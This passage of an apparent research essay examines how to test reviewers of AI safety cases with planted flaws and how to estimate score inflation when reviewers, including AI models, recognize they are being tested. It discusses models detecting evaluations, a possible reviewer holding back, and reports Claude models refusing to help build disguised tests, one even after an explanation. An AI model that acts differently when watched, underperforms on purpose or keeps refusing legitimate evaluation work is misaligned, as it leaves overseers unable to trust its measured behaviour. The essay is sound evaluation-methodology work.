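The drawback of planting flaws in single claims is that they tend to be small and local. Yu and colleagues also asked how far the arguments cover the conclusion, which a reviewer can judge only by considering the whole case. The missing experiment in the network example is a flaw in that coverage. Changing one claim can also contradict another section, which makes the flaw easier to find than the tester intended. It seems best to plant most flaws in single claims, to get enough of them, and add a few that run through the whole argument. The tester should report the catch rates for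 the two types separately, because a good score on the many small flaws could otherwise hide failure on the few large ones.

If the original document is public, as Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is, an AI reviewer may have seen it in training or may find it online, and notice what the tester changed. Cutting off internet access would prevent the search but make the test unlike ordinary work. Zubeldia and colleagues used papers that appeared after every model's training data ended. For safety cases, the tester would ideally plant flaws in the draft that first goes to reviewers, before publication.

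Sometimes the tester can't keep the reviewer from knowing about the test, but can still hide what kind of flaw to look for, as Tkachenko and colleagues hid the name of the poison from their laboratories.

### Whether to announce the programme

Keeping the whole programme secret would give reviewers the least reason for suspicion. But staff whose scores may affect their jobs have a fair claim to know about the testing, and they may stop trusting managers who hide it. Reviewers can consent to a programme without being told about the individual tests, as the study by Evans and colleagues showed with radiologists.

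Announcing blind testing may also improve the work. Hundl and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that blind testing can reduce error rates by up to 46%, depending on how biased the examiners are and what penalties they face. Houston's results can't confirm this because every case was satisfactory.

A general announcement doesn't create a gap by itself, but it can lead to one if it encourages reviewers to hunt for the tests, as Houston's gift cards did. It would be sensible to tell reviewers that planted flaws exist, how the organization will use the scores, and that someone will remove the flaws before any decision, without giving dates or identifying documents. The developer whose safety case is altered and whoever decides on that case should also know about the programme.

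Developers can give AI reviewers the same kind of notice by stating in their instructions that some documents contain planted errors. The statement has to appear in every review, because if it appeared only in tests, reviewers could use it to recognize a test. It is also honest, unlike an assurance that a document with a planted error is real. If developers often gave models false assurances, later models could learn about this from published accounts and disbelieve true assurances.

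A model asked to plant flaws may refuse because it objects to the deception. Souly and colleagues describe a researcher who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help edit transcripts so that models under test would report being in real use. It refused at first, citing concerns about tricking models, but agreed after reading an explanation of why the research mattered. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 refused even with the explanation.

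A standing notice could also make an AI reviewer report doubts it would otherwise consider too weak to mention, in any document it reviews. Testers can check for this by running the reviewer on the same sound documents with and without the notice and comparing the false alarm rates.

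## How can one check whether a catch rate was inflated?

Disguising a test makes recognition less likely, but the tester still has to check whether the disguise worked. Medical researchers have long faced this problem with simulated patients, actors who present rehearsed symptoms to doctors without revealing that they are acting. The researchers score what the doctor asks, examines and prescribes. Since a doctor who spots the actor may behave differently, many of these studies also ask doctors whether they suspected that a patient was an actor.

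### Asking reviewers what they suspected

After each review, a tester can ask the reviewer how likely they think it is that the case was a test. The tester has to ask about both planted and genuine cases, because the answers for planted cases give an estimate of r and the answers for genuine cases give an estimate of f.

Sanson-Fisher, Gordon and Saunders (1988), in *Identification of simulated patients by interns in a casualty setting*, asked 54 hospital interns to report any patients who might be acting. The interns reported definite suspicions in 12 of 152 consultations with actors (8%) and 8 of 328 with genuine patients (2%). Including "probable" suspicions raised these figures to 36 (24%) and 37 (11%). With h and b from the worked example, an r of 24% and an f of 11% would inflate a score by about 6 points. A tester who had asked only about the actors, and assumed that nobody suspected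 genuine patients, would have estimated the inflation at 11 points.

The ratings also divide the planted flaws into those in suspected cases and those in unsuspected cases. In the worked example, the reviewer caught 38 of 40 flaws in suspected cases and 30 of 60 in the others, so h is 95% and b is 50%. With these and f, the tester can estimate the genuine catch rate of 52.25% without knowing of any genuine flaws.

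That estimate assumes that suspicion led to the catches, but a catch can also lead to suspicion. A reviewer who finds a glaring contradiction may then conclude that someone planted it. The same doubt applies to *Family Medicine Residents' Performance with Detected Versus Undetected Simulated Patients* (Kahan, Liu and colleagues, 2004), in which actors posing as problem drinkers visited 56 trainee doctors. The trainees detected the actor on 45 of 104 visits and scored substantially higher on those visits, even when the researchers compared two visits to the same trainee. Kahan and colleagues conclude that the trainees showed more skill once they knew someone was evaluating them. But a trainee who asks more questions about drinking also has more chances to notice that the patient doesn't act like a drinker, which was one of the most common giveaways.

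Some reviewers won't say whether they suspected a test, and those who do may not be typical. Asking can also make reviewers suspicious. In *Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices*, researchers told pharmacists beforehand to telephone whenever they suspected a visit from an actor, which gave the pharmacists a reason to look for one. In *Can patients improve the quality of care they receive?*, a study in Senegal, researchers waited about eight weeks after the visits before phoning the health workers. The question came too late to affect the consultations, but the health workers, who reported being suspicious in 8.6% of them, may have forgotten other suspicions. A compromise is to ask a random half of the reviewers after each case and the rest only at the end. If the first group catches more flaws, the question is probably affecting them.

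For an AI reviewer, the tester can save the review and then put the question to a fresh copy of the model, similar to what Williams and colleagues did with finished conversations in their deployment study. This keeps the question from affecting the review, but it only measures what the model can work out when asked. In their alignment tests, the separate copy recognized nearly every conversation as a test, while the model's own reasoning mentioned being evaluated in only 1.2% to 26.8% of them. The true r for those tests could be anywhere in between, or lower if the model wrote about testing without taking the idea seriously.

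The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about another language model, predicts more such remarks in tests where a user tries to trick the model into breaking its rules, because the model sometimes points out the trick. An AI reviewer could likewise note, as part of an ordinary criticism, that an error looks deliberate.

### Telling a random half

A tester can settle whether suspicion came before the catch by giving all the reviewers the same planted flaws and telling a random half that the case is a test. With the worked example's values, the reviewers who were told would catch 95% of the flaws and the others 68%.

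The 27-point difference understates the full effect of suspicion because 40% of the flaws in the second group are in cases that the reviewers suspect anyway. Dividing 27 by the remaining 60% gives the full effect, 45 points. The tester therefore still needs an estimate of r, and has to assume that being told about a test affects reviewers in the same way as suspecting one. Being told may well have a stronger effect, because it leaves no room for doubt.

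Telling the comparison group that the case is real would not solve this, and it would also be dishonest. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models whose instructions said they were talking to real users still indicated 15% to 55% of the time that they were in an evaluation. It is better to tell the comparison group nothing.

Godlee and colleagues (1998) tried something close to this with journal reviewers. They added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers in five random groups. Four groups knew they were in a study, and the fifth got the paper in the usual way. The trial counted how many of the known weaknesses reviewers mentioned, whereas the *BMJ* trial by Van Rooyen and colleagues rated the quality of reviews. The 221 who replied mentioned two on average, with no significant difference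 between the groups. The abstract reports a combined average of 1.9 for the unaware group and the aware group that worked under the same conditions.

The trial could have missed a modest effect. Each group returned about 44 reports on average. If reviewers' counts varied about as much as expected from chance alone, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.7 weaknesses, or 9 percentage points. It also tested the effect of knowing about a study, which is a weaker cue than knowing that the paper under review contains planted errors.

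The experiment is much easier with AI reviewers, because the tester can run the same model on the same document with and without the notice. Gupta and colleagues used this design when they changed what AI judges read about the consequences of a verdict. They compared verdicts on the same answers, so differences in difficulty between answers could not affect the result. Reviews vary from run to run, so the tester should repeat each condition several times.

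The wording of the notice can change how many errors a model reports. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages, each containing three to seven language errors. In some prompts Yang asked whether the text had errors, in some Yang said that it did, and in others Yang gave a number. Saying that there were errors significantly changed the count for only two of the six models, which reported about 0.6 more errors per passage.

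Stating how many errors to expect had a much larger effect. Yang compared prompts that overstated the number of errors by two with prompts that understated it by two. The four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors with the higher number, almost matching the four-error difference between the prompts. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when asked neutrally. When told there were six, it repeated that one and invented five more. The notice should therefore disclose the test but not the number of flaws, and the tester should check each reported flaw against the list of planted ones.

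The tester should also give both groups some sound cases. Suppose that telling reviewers about the test raises their catch rate from 68% to 95% and their false alarm rate from 10% to 40%. Their d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier for radiologists, would rise only from 1.75 to 1.90. The original score would still be inflated, but most of the extra catches would come from a lower threshold for reporting a flaw rather than a better ability to tell flawed cases from sound ones. Alharbi tested the instruction to cross-check claims, which nearly doubled the catch rate, only on papers with planted errors, so that experiment can't show how many more false complaints the instruction produced.

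### Comparing effort

If a reviewer looks harder at planted cases, the extra work may show up in records of time spent, passages reread or tools used. Zubeldia and colleagues found such differences in Claude Code's logs when they varied its instructions. Given a one-sentence request for a referee's report, it read the paper and replied. With detailed instructions, it took a median of nine turns and ran 21 multi-line Python scripts while reviewing the astrophysics papers. It caught 61% of the planted errors in those papers, up from 29% with the one-sentence request. They also found from the logs that it never retrieved a cited paper, although it could have.

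Those runs differed in their instructions. No published study of AI reviewers seems to have compared effort on planted and ordinary cases in the same way, although the same kind of log would work.

Any good reviewer spends longer on a passage once something looks wrong, so extra effort on a planted flaw isn't enough to show that the reviewer suspected a test. In the safety case about network break-ins, a reviewer who notices that "March" conflicts with the appendix will go back and check both. The tester can get a fairer comparison by editing some passages without adding a flaw, such as by changing an evaluation date to June throughout. If the reviewer spends longer on these than on similar untouched passages, it is probably reacting to the editing. The tester can also look at how carefully the reviewer read the pages before the flaw, which would reveal suspicion that began with the file's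 format or the wording of the request.

Equal effort doesn't rule out inflation, since a suspicious reviewer may report more of what it finds. If an AI reviewer keeps a log, like the one in *ProReviewer*, the tester can count how many flaws reach the log and how many of those reach the final review. If planted and genuine flaws of similar severity reach the log equally often, but more of the planted ones reach the final review, the difference is in reporting.

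### Waiting for genuine flaws to surface

The most direct check is to compare the reviewer's catch rate for planted flaws with the catch rate for genuine flaws discovered later, through an accident, a repeated experiment or a second review. The tester has to search the version the reviewer saw, because if the developer has already repaired everything the reviewer reported, a later search will find only flaws the reviewer missed, and the catch rate for genuine flaws will be zero.

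A later search also tends to find easy flaws, and the reviewer probably caught a larger share of those. Suppose a safety case has 60 easy flaws and 40 hard ones. The reviewer catches 70% of the easy flaws and 20% of the hard ones, or 50 of the 100. A second team, working independently, finds 60% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones, or 36 easy and 4 hard. On average, the reviewer will have caught about 26 of those 40, or 65%. If the reviewer caught 68% of the planted flaws, the tester would see a gap of 3 percentage points when the real gap is 18.

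Flaws found later can also make the reviewer look worse at reading safety cases than it is, if most of them could not have been found by reading the document. For example, an accident may expose a mistake in the code behind a test result. It helps to sort later flaws by how they were discovered and whether the evidence was in the document.

Waiting also gives the tester time to find excuses for a bad result. Williams and colleagues guarded against this by fixing their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the post-release rates, and by using the same automated graders for both. Someone testing a reviewer could record the expected catch rate for genuine flaws, and the rules for what counts as a catch, before the first genuine flaw turns up.

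### How many flaws the comparison takes

Comparing two catch rates takes more flaws than most testers have. To distinguish rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of flaws of each kind is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level in a two-sided test and the 0.84 from the 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For the worked example, p₁ is 0.68 and p₂ is 0.5225:

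n = 7.84 × (0.2176 + 0.2495) / 0.1575² ≈ 148.

The tester therefore needs about 148 planted flaws and 148 known genuine ones. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple both numbers.

This formula assumes that whether a reviewer catches one flaw is independent of whether they catch another, but this is often untrue of flaws in the same document. A confusing document can make all its flaws harder to catch, and one suspicious detail can make the reviewer more alert throughout. If each document has m flaws and the correlation between outcomes in the same document is ρ, the tester needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many flaws as the formula gives.

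Zubeldia and colleagues resampled whole papers when they calculated their margins of error, which allows for correlation between catches in the same paper. For Claude Opus 4.7 with detailed instructions, the margin on the astrophysics papers was ±9.1 points, compared with about ±7.5 if the errors had been independent. The difference corresponds to a within-paper correlation (ρ) of roughly 0.05. For Claude Code, the margin was only ±5.0 points, narrower than independence would give. This may be because nearly every paper had the same mix of errors, or it may be chance, since there were only 15 papers. Alharbi grouped the results by error instead, which stops repeated reviews of one error from counting as new evidence but still treats the errors in one paper as independent.

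With a ρ of 0.05 and ten flaws in each document, the tester needs about 215 flaws of each kind, spread over 22 documents. A company that writes only four safety cases a year can't make up the shortage by planting more flaws in each, because four documents are equivalent to at most 4 ÷ 0.05, or 80, independent flaws. The tester would need at least eight documents even with unlimited flaws in each. With 37 flaws of each kind in each of four safety cases, the tester could reliably detect only a gap of about 26 points or more.

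Comparing the catch rates for planted and genuine flaws within the same documents would help somewhat, because a confusing document lowers both rates. But this comparison would miss any part of the gap that comes from reviewers suspecting a whole document.

Telling a random half of the reviewers about the test is more practical when there are few safety cases. It requires no genuine flaws. By the same formula, distinguishing 95% from 68% takes only about 29 planted flaws in each half. An AI reviewer can review the same flaws under both conditions. The comparison measures how much suspicion matters on those documents, but it can't establish whether the planted flaws are easier to find than genuine ones.

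### Reporting a score that may be inflated

When the tester can't rule out inflation, catch rates may still be good enough to rank reviewers who took the same test, as Buser and colleagues found with airport screeners. Ranking AI reviewers requires more caution, because a newer model may be better at recognizing tests as well as at finding flaws. The tester should publish each model's suspicion ratings beside its catch rate.

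The tester can also declare the test and report the result as a catch rate for recognized flaws. This estimates h, how well the reviewer can do when it knows that someone is checking. A low score is a reason to reject a reviewer, since one that misses half of the flaws in a declared test is unlikely to do better in ordinary work, unless it was holding back. A high score shows only that the reviewer has the skill. A blind test that some reviewers recognized as a test measures a mixture of h and b, so the tester shouldn't report its result as either one.

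Someone deciding on a safety case usually needs an estimate for genuine flaws, and the tester can give a range by assuming values for r, f and h. If s is the planted catch rate, then

b = (s − rh) / (1 − r),

and the genuine catch rate is b + f(h − b), as in the earlier model. The table shows the result for a score of 68% when reviewers suspect 5% of genuine cases.

| Share of planted flaws in suspected cases (r) | Genuine catch rate if h is 80% | Genuine catch rate if h is 95% |
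|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66% | 63% |
| 40% | 61% | 52% |
| 60% | 52% | 31% |

Suspicion ratings can narrow this range. If reviewers suspected as many cases as the interns did when "probable" counted as suspicion, and h was 95%, the genuine catch rate would be about 64%. Without ratings, the tester would have to report the whole range from 31% to 66%. If a reviewer had found 24 genuine flaws, that range would put the number still unfound anywhere from about a dozen to more than 50.

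The range covers only uncertainty about suspicion. Sampling error and any difference in difficulty between planted and genuine flaws widen it further. The tester should state the assumed values next to the result so that readers who think a reviewer would have recognized most of the tests can recalculate the result.
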